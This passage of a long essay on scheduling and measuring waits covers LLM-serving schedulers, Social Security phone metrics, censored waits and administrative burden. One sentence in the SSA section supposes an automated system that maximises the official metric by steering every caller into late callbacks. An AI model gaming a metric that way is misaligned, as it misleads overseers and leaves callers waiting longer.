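Suppose there are two servers with a load of 0.4, and a ten-hour job arrives among many small ones. SRPT gives both servers to small jobs whenever at least two are present. The ten-hour job runs almost only when it is alone, and the second server then has nothing to do. During the job's response time *T*, the two servers have 2*T* hours available. They spend *S* hours on the large job and about 2*ρT* on small ones, and one of them is idle for a share *P* of the time the large job is running. Therefore

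*T ≈ (1 + P)S / (2(1 − ρ))*

Under SRPT, *P* is close to 1 and the large job takes about 16.7 hours. If one server instead works on the large job from start to finish while the other handles the small jobs at a load of 0.8, *P* falls to 0.2 and the large job takes about 10 hours. This gain isn't possible with a single server, because any time it spends on a large job is taken from the small ones.

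The full rule, also named SPLIT, has one of *n* servers always take the largest job and finish it, while the others run SRPT. It is strongly tail-optimal when the load is below (*n* − 1)/*n*. At higher loads, this rule would leave too little capacity for small jobs, so a variant sends every job above a size threshold to the reserved server. With the right threshold, it comes as close to optimal as desired. When job sizes aren't known in advance, another variant starts every job on the ordinary servers and moves a job to the reserved server if it hasn't finished after a set time. The proof for this variant relies on an approximation, but simulations agree with it.

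SPLIT's gains over SRPT appear far out in the tail. In one simulated setting with three servers at half load, SPLIT did better at the 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles but worse at the 99th. With a somewhat less heavy tail, it did better at all three. The researchers say they have no clean explanation for the gain.

Under the threshold variant, the servers on each side of the threshold need enough capacity for the work they receive. Otherwise a separate backlog forms, as happened with the VA's specialized teams. Reserving one caseworker for complex files protects those files only if that caseworker can keep up with them.

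### One class behind a good overall tail

Even a good measure of the tail can mislead if it pools all classes. In the one-caseworker office, the worst-off 5% of all cases wait 374 minutes on average under first come first served and 370 under simple-first. A manager who tracked CVaR would see a slight improvement, and the overall mean would fall by more than half. But almost all of the worst-off 5% under simple-first are complex cases. Among complex cases alone, the average wait for the worst-off 5% rises from 374 minutes to 632.

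AI services give larger examples. Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, simulated the servers behind large language models using logs from Alibaba's cloud. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the log of automated requests, the median prompt has 574 tokens and the longest 66,446. Each request has targets for how soon the first token of the answer should appear and how quickly the rest should follow. The researchers sorted prompts into six bins by length, with the shortest half in one bin and the longest 1% in another. They then calculated the percentage of requests in each bin that met their targets, *A*, and combined the six percentages with Jain's index:

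*J = (ΣAᵢ)² / (n ΣAᵢ²)*

Here *n* is the number of bins. The index is 1 if every bin does equally well and 1/*n* if only one bin has any success. If a service met every target for the shortest 90% of prompts and none for the longest 10%, three of the six bins would succeed completely and the other three would fail, so the index would be 0.5 even though the service met 90% of its targets.

On this log, with the model Qwen-2-72B, first-come, first-served scheduling missed targets for requests of every length, because short requests got stuck behind long ones. Shortest-first scheduling missed few targets for short requests and nearly all for long ones. QoServe, a scheduler that considers deadlines and delays some requests during overload, showed the same pattern as shortest-first. Either of these last two could look good on its overall score, because most requests are short.

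A service that met only 5% of its targets in every bin would still score a perfect 1 on Jain's index. A service that meets every target except those for one group of prompts scores 0.83, whether that group is the longest 1% or the shortest 50%. Anyone who judges a service by the index should also ask for the percentage of targets met in each bin.

The targets also explain part of the result. In the main comparison, every automated request on Qwen-2-72B had a target of about half a second for its first token, whatever its length. Some very long prompts probably need more than that even on an idle machine, so they would miss the target in any order of service. When Adnan and colleagues gave longer prompts more time, on a log that mixes several uses, their scheduler's advantage over QoServe in missed targets fell from 31% to 11%, though the 31% is an average over many logs, so the two figures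 aren't strictly comparable.

The researchers checked their simulator against real hardware on prompts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its average error was 1.2–5.2% for the time to process a prompt and 9.1–18.7% for the time to generate an answer. They did not check its predictions of waits or missed targets, where a small error in processing time can cause a large error when the system is near full load. In the one-caseworker office, service times 5% longer would double the mean wait. The difference between short and long requests is probably too large for such errors to explain, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

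### A budget for waiting

Cascade, the scheduler that Adnan and colleagues propose, gives each request a latency budget, which is its target minus the predicted time to process its prompt. If the target is 9 seconds, a prompt that needs 6 seconds can wait 3, and one that needs 0.1 seconds can wait 8.9. The budget shrinks as the request waits, and Cascade runs the request with the least budget left first, so short prompts no longer always go ahead of long ones.

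This order does badly during overload. With ten 6-second prompts and sixty 0.1-second prompts, all with 9-second targets, it starts with the long ones and meets only one of the seventy targets. Cascade therefore adds a penalty for long processing times and increases it as the backlog grows. Here the penalty moves all sixty short prompts to the front, and they finish within 6 seconds. Requests that have already missed their target go behind the others, but Cascade never drops them.

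On average, Cascade missed 31% fewer targets than QoServe while treating the length bins more evenly. But it doesn't remove the conflict between classes in an overloaded system, and some requests still wait extremely long. In a test on Llama-3-70B, half the requests got their first token within 0.52 seconds, but the 90th percentile was 3,587 seconds, so one request in ten waited about an hour or more.

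### Other remedies

Aging, an older idea, raises a request's priority as it waits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving*, score each request by its waiting time times a positive weight, *α*, plus its remaining prompt tokens times a negative weight, *β*. Each second of waiting therefore offsets *α*/|*β*| tokens, so the designer can work out the limit on overtaking from the weights. If that ratio is 100, new 100-token prompts can overtake a 1,000-token prompt only during its first 9 seconds of waiting.

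Their experiment is a weak test of that protection. Starvation requires a steady stream of new short requests, but they sent all 200 requests within 20 seconds, to one graphics processor that needed minutes to clear them. They also didn't compare aging with a shortest-first rule. Compared with first come first served, aging reduced the mean response time from 118.7 to 106.6 seconds and the 95th percentile from 195.7 to 183.6. With larger blocks of work between scheduling decisions, the mean rose slightly.

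UniBoost, the scheduler in *Beyond Prediction*, applies Yu and Scully's approach to language models. It gives each request a head start that shrinks as the request receives service, so it doesn't have to predict the length of the answer, which is difficult because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary greatly in length. UniBoost also adjusts *γ* to the response times it observes. In a test in which 70% of requests involved long reasoning, its 99th-percentile response time was 35% lower than that of an SRPT-style scheduler given the exact answer lengths, but its mean response time was 19% higher. The optimality proof doesn't apply here, because language-model servers process many requests at once, have limited memory and sometimes handle answers with heavy-tailed lengths. *Beyond Prediction* concludes that no single scheduler is best for every workload.

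Isolation protects individual clients (the customers or accounts that share a server) rather than types of request. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from when a client would get each token if it had its fair share of the machine to itself. The paper's system, FairInference, is designed to deliver each token at most a chosen delay, *δ*, later than that, whatever the other clients do. This limit applies only to clients that stay within their share.

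They tested it with seven ordinary clients, whose requests came from real chatbot conversations, and one client that asked for very long answers. The table gives the ordinary clients' 99th-percentile times in seconds.

| System | First token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory share for each client | 0.83 | 64.7 |
| FairInference, *δ* = 1 second | 1.15 | 35.8 |
| VTC | 171 | 217 |
| DLPM | 273 | 356 |
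| SGLang, no fairness rule | 512 | 546 |

The Virtual Token Counter (VTC) gives priority to the clients that have received the fewest tokens, and DLPM adds a preference for requests that can reuse earlier work. Both even out the tokens that clients receive over time, but an individual request can still wait for minutes. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that equal token counts can mean very different waits, depending on whether they come from many short requests or a few long ones. Its scheduler counts a request less heavily against the client if the request has waited, and ten seconds of waiting and processing halve the amount counted.

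Isolation slows the demanding client, which received 42% fewer answer tokens per second under FairInference than under VTC. The guarantee holds only up to a certain rate of incoming prompts, and Bali and colleagues tested it on one graphics processor with a small model. More importantly for classes, the guarantee compares a client with itself running alone. A client that sends only long documents is protected from other clients, but one that sends both long and short requests has no assurance about the long ones. If the client is a company with thousands of users, no individual user has a guarantee.

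The word "fair" has several meanings in this research. *FairBatching* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe how computing time is divided between reading new prompts and continuing answers already under way. A designer who adopts a "fair" scheduler has to check who or what it treats equally.

### Do length classes track groups of people?

None of this evidence directly shows how long different groups of people wait. Adnan and colleagues divide requests by length, Bali and colleagues divide them by client, and the Alibaba logs are anonymous. A direct test would need data that links waits to users' languages or other characteristics.

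Language is the most plausible link. The software that divides text into tokens learns them from a large body of text, and its tokens are usually longer for languages that are common in that text. The same message can therefore take more tokens in a less common language. Speakers of such languages may also wait longer, but this is only an inference.

Suppose an overloaded service uses shortest-first and promptly serves only prompts under 1,000 tokens. An English message of 600 tokens gets through at once, but the same message translated into a language where it takes 1,200 tokens waits with the long documents. Under first come first served, both would wait equally long for service to begin, though the translation would take longer to process. Cascade would give the translation a smaller latency budget, which would move it forward in quiet periods, but the penalty for processing time could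 move it back during overload.

The effect could also be small. The longest prompt in the log of automated requests is more than 100 times as long as the median, and differences between languages can't explain most of that gap. Documents, computer code and earlier turns of a conversation probably make up much of the long class. Adnan and colleagues give coding agents and multi-turn reasoning as examples of long requests, so many of the people who wait longest may be professional programmers, unless they pay for priority. That would be a different fairness problem from the one language raises.

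A provider or an outside auditor could find out by sending the same messages in several languages at the same time, in both quiet and busy periods. They would need to record the token count, the wait before processing and the processing time separately. If the translations take longer to process in both periods, the cause is the extra tokens. If they also wait longer before processing starts, but only in busy periods, the service rule is the likely cause of that wait.

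## Measure waits so that nobody drops out of the figures

Means, percentiles and CVaR are all calculated from a list of waits, and the people who wait longest are the most likely to be missing from it. In the overloaded office where ten simple cases arrive each hour, complex cases never start, so the average wait over completed cases would look excellent because it leaves them out.

### When the clock starts and stops

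In an invented example, a widow calls a benefits agency on April 1 and gets a busy signal. She gets through on April 3, and an employee gives her an appointment on May 8, when she sits in the lobby for 6 minutes. She completes her file on May 20 by sending in a missing certificate, and receives her first payment on June 30. Her wait is 6 minutes if the agency counts only her time in the lobby, 35 days if it counts from the booking to the appointment, 41 days from the complete file to the payment, and 90 days from her first call to the payment. The agency could publish any of these figures from accurate records.

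Real figures differ almost as much. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, survivor and disability benefits in the US, puts the average wait for field-office visitors with appointments at 5.9 minutes from October 2025 to April 2026, counted from when the visitor arrives. But as of August 2025, more than half of retirees and survivors were waiting over a month for an appointment to apply, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026).

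An office also has to decide when the clock pauses or restarts. Many offices would want to pause it while an applicant gathers documents, since they can't control that delay, but the recorded wait would then leave out the time an applicant spends getting the wrong document because the office's letter was unclear. If the clock restarts whenever someone redials or reapplies, one long wait is recorded as several short ones. The safest practice is to record the time of every event, including failed attempts, and to link the attempts that come from one person. Anyone can then calculate the wait under whichever rule they prefer.

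The average wait also depends on which cases are counted. Most offices use the cases they completed in a month. Suppose an office completes 100 cases a month, each after a wait of 10 days, and one month it also clears 20 old cases that have waited 300 days. Its average rises from 10 days to 58 in the month when it does the most for the people who have waited longest. Following everyone who *arrived* in a given month avoids this, but some of those people will still be waiting when the figures are due.

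### People who leave and people still waiting

A wait is censored when nobody knows its full length because the person gave up, the system dropped them or they are still in line. The office knows only that the full wait would be longer than the time recorded.

Suppose six people apply on the same day. The office serves three of them, after 10, 30 and 60 days. Two give up, after 20 and 40 days, and the sixth is still waiting on day 90. The completed cases have a mean wait of 33 days and a median of 30. Counting the other three as if the office had served them on days 20, 40 and 90 raises the mean to 42 days. That is still too low, because each of those three would have had to wait longer to be served.

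Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a better method in 1958. Each time the office serves someone, find the share of people then in line who remain unserved, and multiply these shares together. On day 10 there are six people in line and five remain. By day 30 one has given up, so four are in line and three remain. On day 60 there are two in line and one remains. The estimated chance of waiting more than 60 days is therefore 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 31%. In general,

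*S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)*

where *S(t)* is the chance of waiting longer than *t*, *dᵢ* is the number of people served at time *tᵢ*, *nᵢ* is the number in line just before, and the product runs over all service times up to *t*. People who give up count in *nᵢ* for as long as they stay. In the example *S* is 83% after day 10, 62.5% after day 30 and 31% after day 60. It first falls below one half on day 60, so the estimated median is 60 days, twice the median of the completed cases.

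The method can't give a mean here because nobody knows how long the sixth person will wait. The problem is worse for CVaR because the censored waits are often the longest. Counting each censored wait at its length so far gives a lower bound for both measures.

Kaplan and Meier's method also assumes that people who leave would have faced the same remaining wait as those who stay. A log of calls to the SSA's national telephone line shows how this assumption can fail. In June 2025, staff in Senator Elizabeth Warren's office called the line 51 times over six days, about once an hour, and waited for an employee. Employees answered 19 of the calls, after 102 minutes on average. The line dropped 23 calls, and the callers hung up during the other 9.

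The median wait was 87 minutes for answered calls, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate from the same log is 135 minutes. The share answered within two hours is 68% of answered calls, 48% by the Kaplan–Meier estimate and 25% of all 51 calls. The 48% is an estimate for a caller who never gives up and whom the line never drops, while the 25% is what happened to the people who called. A target for the share of all callers served within a time limit is harder to meet with inflated figures, because every dropped call counts against it.

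But the 48% is probably too high even for a persistent caller. None of the 22 calls placed at 2 p.m. or later got an answer, compared with 19 of the 29 placed earlier. The calculation gives afternoon callers who gave up the same chance of an answer as morning callers, and nothing in the log supports that. Separate estimates for morning and afternoon would be better, though the afternoon data include no answered calls. The sample is also small, and a critic of the agency collected it.

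### Social Security's telephone figures

The SSA had been reporting much shorter waits than Warren's staff found, and its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, agreed to an independent review. The resulting audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), covers fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

The agency's main measure is the average speed of answer, which was about 15 minutes for the year. It is timed from when a caller asks to speak to an employee, so it leaves out time in the automated menu, which averaged 2.6 minutes from May to September. If the expected wait is over 5 minutes, the system offers a callback that keeps the caller's place in line. The table shows how the measure treats each outcome.

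| What happens to the caller | What the measure counts |
|---|---|
| Holds until an employee answers | The time on hold |
| Accepts the first offer of a callback | Zero minutes |
| Holds, then accepts a later offer | Only the time on hold |
| Hangs up while holding | Nothing; the call is left out |
| Misses three callback attempts | Nothing; the call is left out |
| Gets no callback by the end of the day | Nothing; the call is left out |
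| Gets a busy message | Nothing; the call is left out |

Most callers who reached an employee did so through a callback. There were 23.8 million of them, and they waited 108.6 minutes on average. Employees answered another 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold, for an average of 59 minutes according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Combining the two gives an average for everyone whom employees served:

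*(23.8 × 108.6 + 9.3 × 59) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes*

This calculation uses those figures, but neither the agency nor the auditors published it. Replacing the 108.6 with zero gives 16.6 minutes, close to the official average. So nearly all of the gap between 15 and 95 minutes comes from counting callbacks as zero.

The same approach works month by month. Callers who stayed on hold in January 2025 waited 100 minutes on average, and the average speed of answer was 29.7 minutes, which implies that about 30% of the callers served had held. The rest waited an average of 152 minutes for a callback, so the overall average was about 137 minutes. The same calculation gives about 46 minutes for September. Kornfield and Rein (2026) report in *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* that an unpublished draft of the audit included a "total wait time" that ranged from 46 minutes to over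 two hours. According to the document's revision history, that figure was removed after the agency reviewed the draft, but readers can apparently still estimate it from the numbers that remained.

Even the 95-minute figure covers only people who got through. About 25 million calls ended without service. Some callers hung up after waiting an average of 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month, and others didn't pick up when the system called them back. The SSA also cancels any callback that employees haven't made by the end of the day. Someone who asks for a callback at 2 p.m. and hears nothing by closing time has waited five hours, has to start again the next morning, and isn't counted in any average. The cancellations also lower the callback average, because they exclude waits that would have lasted overnight.

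Of the roughly 58 million calls that either reached an employee or ended without service, about 33 million (57%) reached an employee. Because this figure counts calls rather than people, someone who got through on the third try adds two failures and one success. The share of people who eventually reached an employee was therefore probably higher, and their true waits were longer than any of the figures above.

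The auditors couldn't give a median because the agency had no data on one. With only averages, readers can't tell whether the callback wait of 108.6 minutes was typical or a minority waited most of the day. The agency also didn't record the waiting times it quoted to callers who accepted callbacks, so nobody can check how often it called back when expected.

Another 34.7 million callers count as served by automation, which includes a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. A caller who wants a replacement Medicare card may well prefer a machine that answers at once, but little is known about whether the others got what they needed. The agency reports that 87% of callers had their issue resolved on first contact, but that figure comes from a post-call survey that isn't available to people who dealt only with automation. Until April 2025, the agency also counted each automated response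 as a separate call, so someone who asked the system two questions counted twice.

### Two readings of the same audit

The auditors recalculated the published figures, found them accurate and concluded that service had improved. The agency's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* quotes that conclusion and says the "average wait time" fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. Bisignano has defended the measure to lawmakers, saying, "We measure it the same way every industry does," according to *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*. In July 2025 the agency removed most other telephone measures from its website. Nextgov reports that Bisignano said this was to avoid discouraging people from calling.

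Warren accused Bisignano of lying about wait times. Romig and O'Connor argue more carefully that the average speed of answer misrepresents what callers experience, because it leaves out those who never get through and counts most other callers' waits as zero.

The auditors' data support the claim that service improved. Between January and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 100 minutes to 19, and the average wait for a callback fell from 152 minutes to 62. Abandoned calls fell from 3.4 million a month to 911,000. Counting callback waits as zero could not have produced these declines, though January was an unusually busy month. The comparison with the previous year is weaker evidence. In *Commissioner Bisignano Sends End of Year Letter to Congress* (2025), the agency reports that "wait times" fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 15. But Romig and O'Connor date the callback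 option to 2024, so part of that drop may come from more callers being counted as waiting zero minutes.

Critics are right, however, that the average understates how long people wait. Someone who hears that the average wait is 7 minutes will expect to talk to a person in about 7 minutes, but in September they would more likely have waited an hour for a callback. An automated system with this measure as its objective could score perfectly, without falsifying anything, by persuading every caller to accept the first callback offer, however late the callbacks came.

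### Moving staff to the phones

In July 2025 the SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the national phone line, which raised the number of people available to answer it from about 4,050 to 5,030. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Queueing theory predicts a large drop when a line near full load gets a quarter more staff, although other changes could have contributed to this one. These employees do no field-office work on the days they answer national calls. SSA managers told the auditors that they were monitoring waits in the offices and had found no major issues, but the auditors did not examine this themselves.

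The agency has since moved more people. Romig and O'Connor count another 500 from field offices in December 2025 and 800 from claims processing in January 2026. The SSA's own figures for October to April allow a rough look at both sides of the move:

| October to April | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National line: average speed of answer (minutes) | 34.0 | 20.3 | 8.4 |
| National line: callers served by employees (millions) | 16.3 | 17.5 | 22.9 |
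| Field offices: calls received (millions) | 33.5 | 43.7 | 32.1 |
| Field offices: callers served by employees (millions) | 14.7 | 15.3 | 11.8 |
| Field offices: average visitor wait (minutes) | 29.7 | 23.4 | 20.8 |

Compared with two years earlier, employees served 40% more callers on the national line and 20% fewer at field offices, which had received only 4% fewer calls. Across both, they served 12% more. So a good part of the gain on the national line was offset by a loss for people who called their local office, though automation handled 5.7 million field-office calls in the latest period and none in the first. This partly supports the critics in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), who argue that the agency is shifting bottlenecks. But visitors spend less time in the lobby, and pending items at the centers that process claims fell from 6.2 million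 in April 2025 to 4.9 million a year later, despite the transfers.

The average speed of answer has kept falling. It was 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026 as a whole, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), and 0.6 minutes in July, according to an agency release in the Cibola Citizen. Callbacks still count as zero in this average, so 0.6 minutes could mean that everyone holds for 36 seconds, or that one caller in fifty holds for half an hour and the rest accept callbacks that come an hour later. Bisignano confirmed the zero count at a hearing in June 2026 and said callbacks generally come in under 30 minutes, as reported in 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security's Bisignano Reports 'Record Low' Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*. That would be a large improvement on the 62 minutes of September 2025. Publishing the callback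 average each month would show whether waits have fallen that far, but as of March 2026 the agency had stopped doing so.

Some staff reassignments are also becoming permanent. Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (December 2026) described a further round of reassignments meant to improve telephone service, and the affected employees' concerns about what it would mean for beneficiaries.

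### Waits that begin before anyone makes a record

When a tree falls across a sidewalk, the city usually measures the wait from the first report, but the people who have to walk around the tree have been waiting since it fell. If residents of one neighborhood report problems later than those of another, they wait longer even when the city responds equally fast to every report.

This delay is hard to measure because nobody records when the tree fell. A neighborhood with few reports may have few fallen trees, or it may have residents who seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to distinguish these cases. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and the rate of later reports about the same problem shows how quickly residents report problems of that kind.

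The method assumes that people report a given problem independently and at a steady average rate, *λ*, a Poisson process like the arrivals in the earlier queueing formulas. In such a process, the average time from the fall to the first report is the same as the average time from one report to the next, 1/*λ*. To estimate *λ*, count the duplicates that arrive after the first report and divide by the time during which they could have arrived:

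*λ = total duplicate reports / total time observed*

Suppose a neighborhood has 30 fallen trees, and the city inspects each one 10 days after the first report, which gives 300 days of observation in total. If 60 duplicates arrive in that time, *λ* is 0.2 a day and the average reporting delay is 5 days. If another neighborhood with the same number of trees and the same inspection times produces 30 duplicates, its average delay is 10 days.

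Nobody knows when the tree fell, so the observation period can't start then. Liu and colleagues proved that the calculation remains valid if the period ends at the inspection, even though cities tend to inspect sooner when a problem draws many reports. If the period ended just before the second report, every count would be zero. The team also removed repeat reports by the same caller, which are weak evidence of how fast other residents would respond.

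They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that the public made to New York City's parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The estimates adjust for the type of problem, the tree's condition and size, and the risk an inspector assigned to it. The table gives average reporting delays in days for three typical cases.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 | 4.3 |
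| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 | 221.2 |

Residents of Queens take about twice as long in each case. This ratio is more reliable than the number of days, because the delays in the table don't account for one feature of the fitted model. The model treats about two-thirds of problems as drawing no duplicate reports in the observation period, whatever the reporting rate. The comparison between boroughs is much the same without this feature.

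Reporting was faster in neighborhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates, more white residents and, above all, higher population density. The associations with income and race remained after the researchers controlled for density, but they don't establish a cause. In Chicago, density and the share of Black residents had the same relationships with reporting speed as in New York, but some other characteristics did not.

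For the problems that the department rated most urgent, the median time from occurrence to completed work was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. The delay before anyone reported the problem made up a substantial part of the total, on the same scale as the waits for inspection and repair. A city that measures waits from the first report would miss this delay, and so would any software that ranks cases by the date on file. The researchers suggest ranking cases by the estimated date of occurrence instead.

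The method works for problems that many strangers walk past. It doesn't easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment, because the few people who know about them are likely to talk to each other before anyone reports. This is a serious gap, because heating and hot water problems make up 35.9% of complaints to New York's 311 line, the largest category, according to *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, and the city inspects most buildings only after someone complains. Benefit claims are private too, and nobody files a duplicate for a widow who hasn't yet called or who gave up after a busy signal. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* notes that without further assumptions, an unreported problem looks the same in the data as no problem. For private needs, an agency has to look outside its own queue, for example by surveying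 tenants about their heating or comparing its applicants with death records to find survivors who never applied.

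## Establish who bears the waiting and what it costs them

A month without benefits does far more damage to someone whose rent is due than to someone with savings, but even a complete record of waiting times doesn't show the difference. Public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide administrative burden into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a program exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs come from filling in forms, collecting documents and attending interviews. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's affairs.

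Delay can add to all three costs. An hour on hold is a compliance cost. Trying to find out whether a claim is lost or just slow is a learning cost, and worrying about it is a psychological one. Delay also costs people money directly, for example through interest on what they borrow while a claim is pending.

In the introduction to a research symposium on these burdens, Moynihan stresses that they accumulate, because poorer families often depend on several programs at once, such as food assistance, childcare and public housing. If each of five programs independently gives one applicant in ten a long delay, 41% of people who apply to all five will face at least one. Each program could still report that it handled 90% of its cases promptly.

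For *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality* (2022), Martin, Delaney and Doyle asked 2,243 UK adults how much time they spent on administrative tasks and how they felt during them. Respondents averaged about an hour a day. People in poor health or with money problems reported feeling worse during every type of task, especially those tied to their situation, such as claiming benefits. This doesn't show that the tasks caused the difference, since people in difficulty may feel worse whatever they are doing.

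### Who waits longer

The broadest US evidence comes from time diaries in the American Time Use Survey, in which each participant accounts for a single day. *Examining inequality in the time cost of waiting* (Holt and Vinopal, 2023) used 17 years of this data, according to *Social Inequities Reflected in Wait Times* (Hartley, 2023). Low-income people were one percentage point more likely than high-income people to wait for a service on an average day, and when they did wait, they waited 12 minutes longer. Averaged over all days, the gap is only about a minute a day, or six hours a year.

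Differences in family obligations, demographics, education, working time or travel time did not explain the gap. One possible explanation is that low-income people rely on more crowded clinics and offices. Holt and Vinopal also reported that high-income Black people waited as long, on average, as low-income people of any race.

Hall and Thiele (2025), in *A comment on "Examining Inequality in the Time Cost of Waiting"*, reran the analysis and found two minor coding errors and five places where the code didn't match the paper's description. They concluded that the unadjusted income gap is robust, the adjusted gap is robust only in some versions of the analysis, and the finding about race is not robust. In their *Response to Replication of Examining Inequality in the Time Cost of Waiting* (2025), Holt and Vinopal acknowledged an error in handling missing incomes but said that correcting it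 barely changed the estimates. They also objected that Hall and Thiele had read too much into the abstract's brief wording and had broadened the definition of waiting to include more leisure and entertainment services. The income gap is therefore fairly secure, but the finding about race should carry little weight until the dispute is settled.

Diaries also capture only the time that waiting takes out of a person's day. Someone whose disability claim has been pending for 80 days would probably record almost none of that time as waiting. And because each person describes only one day, the survey can't show whether the same people wait repeatedly.

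Health system records cover some of the longer waits. *Waiting times in healthcare* (García-Corchero and Jiménez-Rubio, 2022) found that waits for specialists in Spain's public system varied with education, employment and income. The size of a gap can depend on the service. *Disparities in Wait Times for Care Among US Veterans* found that before the pandemic, Black veterans waited about two days longer than white veterans for orthopedic care after adjustment, but waits for cardiology did not differ significantly.

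Elections provide a large sample of short waits. In *Racial Disparities in Voting Wait Times*, Chen, Haggag and colleagues (2019) used smartphone location records to measure how long people spent at polling places in the 2016 US presidential election. They included phones that came within 60 meters of a polling place and registered inside the building on Election Day, unless the phones also spent time there in the week before or after. This left 154,489 likely voters at 43,413 polling places.

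The average visit took 19 minutes, including the time to vote. Visits in entirely Black neighborhoods averaged about 5 minutes (29%) longer than those in entirely white ones. The relative gap was larger for long visits, with those in entirely Black neighborhoods 74% more likely to exceed half an hour, the limit that a presidential commission had recommended.

The gap remained when the researchers compared polling places within the same county. Voters' arrival times, state voting laws and the number of registered voters assigned to a polling place explained little of it. The study doesn't identify the cause. The order of service is an unlikely explanation, because polling places normally serve voters in order of arrival. Some neighborhoods may have had fewer machines or poll workers per voter. If so, a city could apply the same service rule everywhere and still make one group wait longer.

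Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reached a different result. Observers with stopwatches at 528 polling places found that checking in took only 12 seconds longer in areas where most residents belonged to minorities. But that estimate adjusts for the number of poll workers per voter, and a shortage of poll workers could be the reason for longer lines. The smartphone data also leave out the longest waits, because the researchers excluded poll workers by dropping anyone who stayed over two hours. In addition, a voter who saw a long line and left would look like someone who voted quickly.

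### When people lose the benefit

None of these comparisons shows how a longer wait affects the person waiting. Researchers can measure that only when waits lengthen for reasons unrelated to the people in line.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closings of Social Security field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. The later group is a good comparison because it would also lose an office, and the timing of closings appeared effectively random. The table shows the changes after a closing, both in areas that lost their nearest office and in areas served by neighboring offices that took on the closed office's work.

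| Measure | Nearest office closed | Neighboring office areas |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for walk-in visitors | +36% | +20% |
| Average time for the office to process an application | +12% | +6% |
| Applications that took over 40 days to process | +70% | +43% |
| Disability applications | −10% | −5% |
| People awarded benefits | −16% | −9% |

Average processing time rose by only 3.4 days in the areas that lost an office, but the number of very slow applications rose by more than two-thirds.

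The neighboring areas provide the best evidence on waiting itself. Residents there kept the same nearest office, so they had no farther to travel, but that office became busier and fewer of them applied. For the areas that lost an office, Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the decline in applications to congestion, 4% to driving distance and 42% to other costs of switching offices. Five more minutes in a lobby can't alone have deterred many people. The researchers treat the recorded waits as a sign of general congestion, which also affects people who apply by phone.

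Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates. They fell by 11% among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year and by 4% among those who had earned over $25,000.

A scheduling rule can have similar effects even when it treats everyone alike. San Francisco requires people who receive food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) to show periodically that they still qualify, including through an interview with a caseworker. To even out caseworkers' workloads, the county sorted cases by number and assigned interview dates in rotation, which made the dates effectively random. But everyone had to finish by the last day of the month, so some people had four weeks to reschedule a missed interview or find a missing document, while others had a few days.

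*Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found that late interview dates reduced the chance of keeping benefits by 22%, or 10 percentage points, in data covering about 40,000 cases. People with late dates were just as likely to complete the interview on the original date, but those who missed it had less time to arrange another. The average loss was $550, but losses varied widely. About three-quarters of the people who lost benefits because of a late date got them back within weeks, while the other quarter stayed off the program for at least a year and lost up to about $2,000 each.

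This result matters for anyone who gives waiting a fixed weight per hour, as the *cμ* rule does. Moving an interview from the 3rd to the 10th may barely affect a recipient, while moving it from the 20th to the 27th may make them lose a year of food assistance. A schedule that minimized the average wait or leveled the workload would treat the two changes as equal.

Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2024), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested a remedy in Los Angeles County, where missed interviews were the main reason for denials. In 2018–2019 the county denied 33.7% of applications for a missed interview and 6.5% for ineligibility, according to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. The county normally chose an interview time without asking the applicant. In the experiment, a random three-quarters of about 65,000 applicants also received a number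 they could call for an immediate interview whenever it suited them. Callers waited 2.5 minutes on average.

Within five days, the county had approved 27% of the applications in this group, compared with 14% in the control group. By the 30-day deadline, the figures were 55% and 49%. Some people in the control group caught up by reapplying, so after five months the share who had ever received benefits differed by 2.8 percentage points. Giannella and colleagues found no sign that the new line worsened results for the control group, as it could have by drawing caseworkers away from scheduled interviews. Offices with low approval rates improved most.

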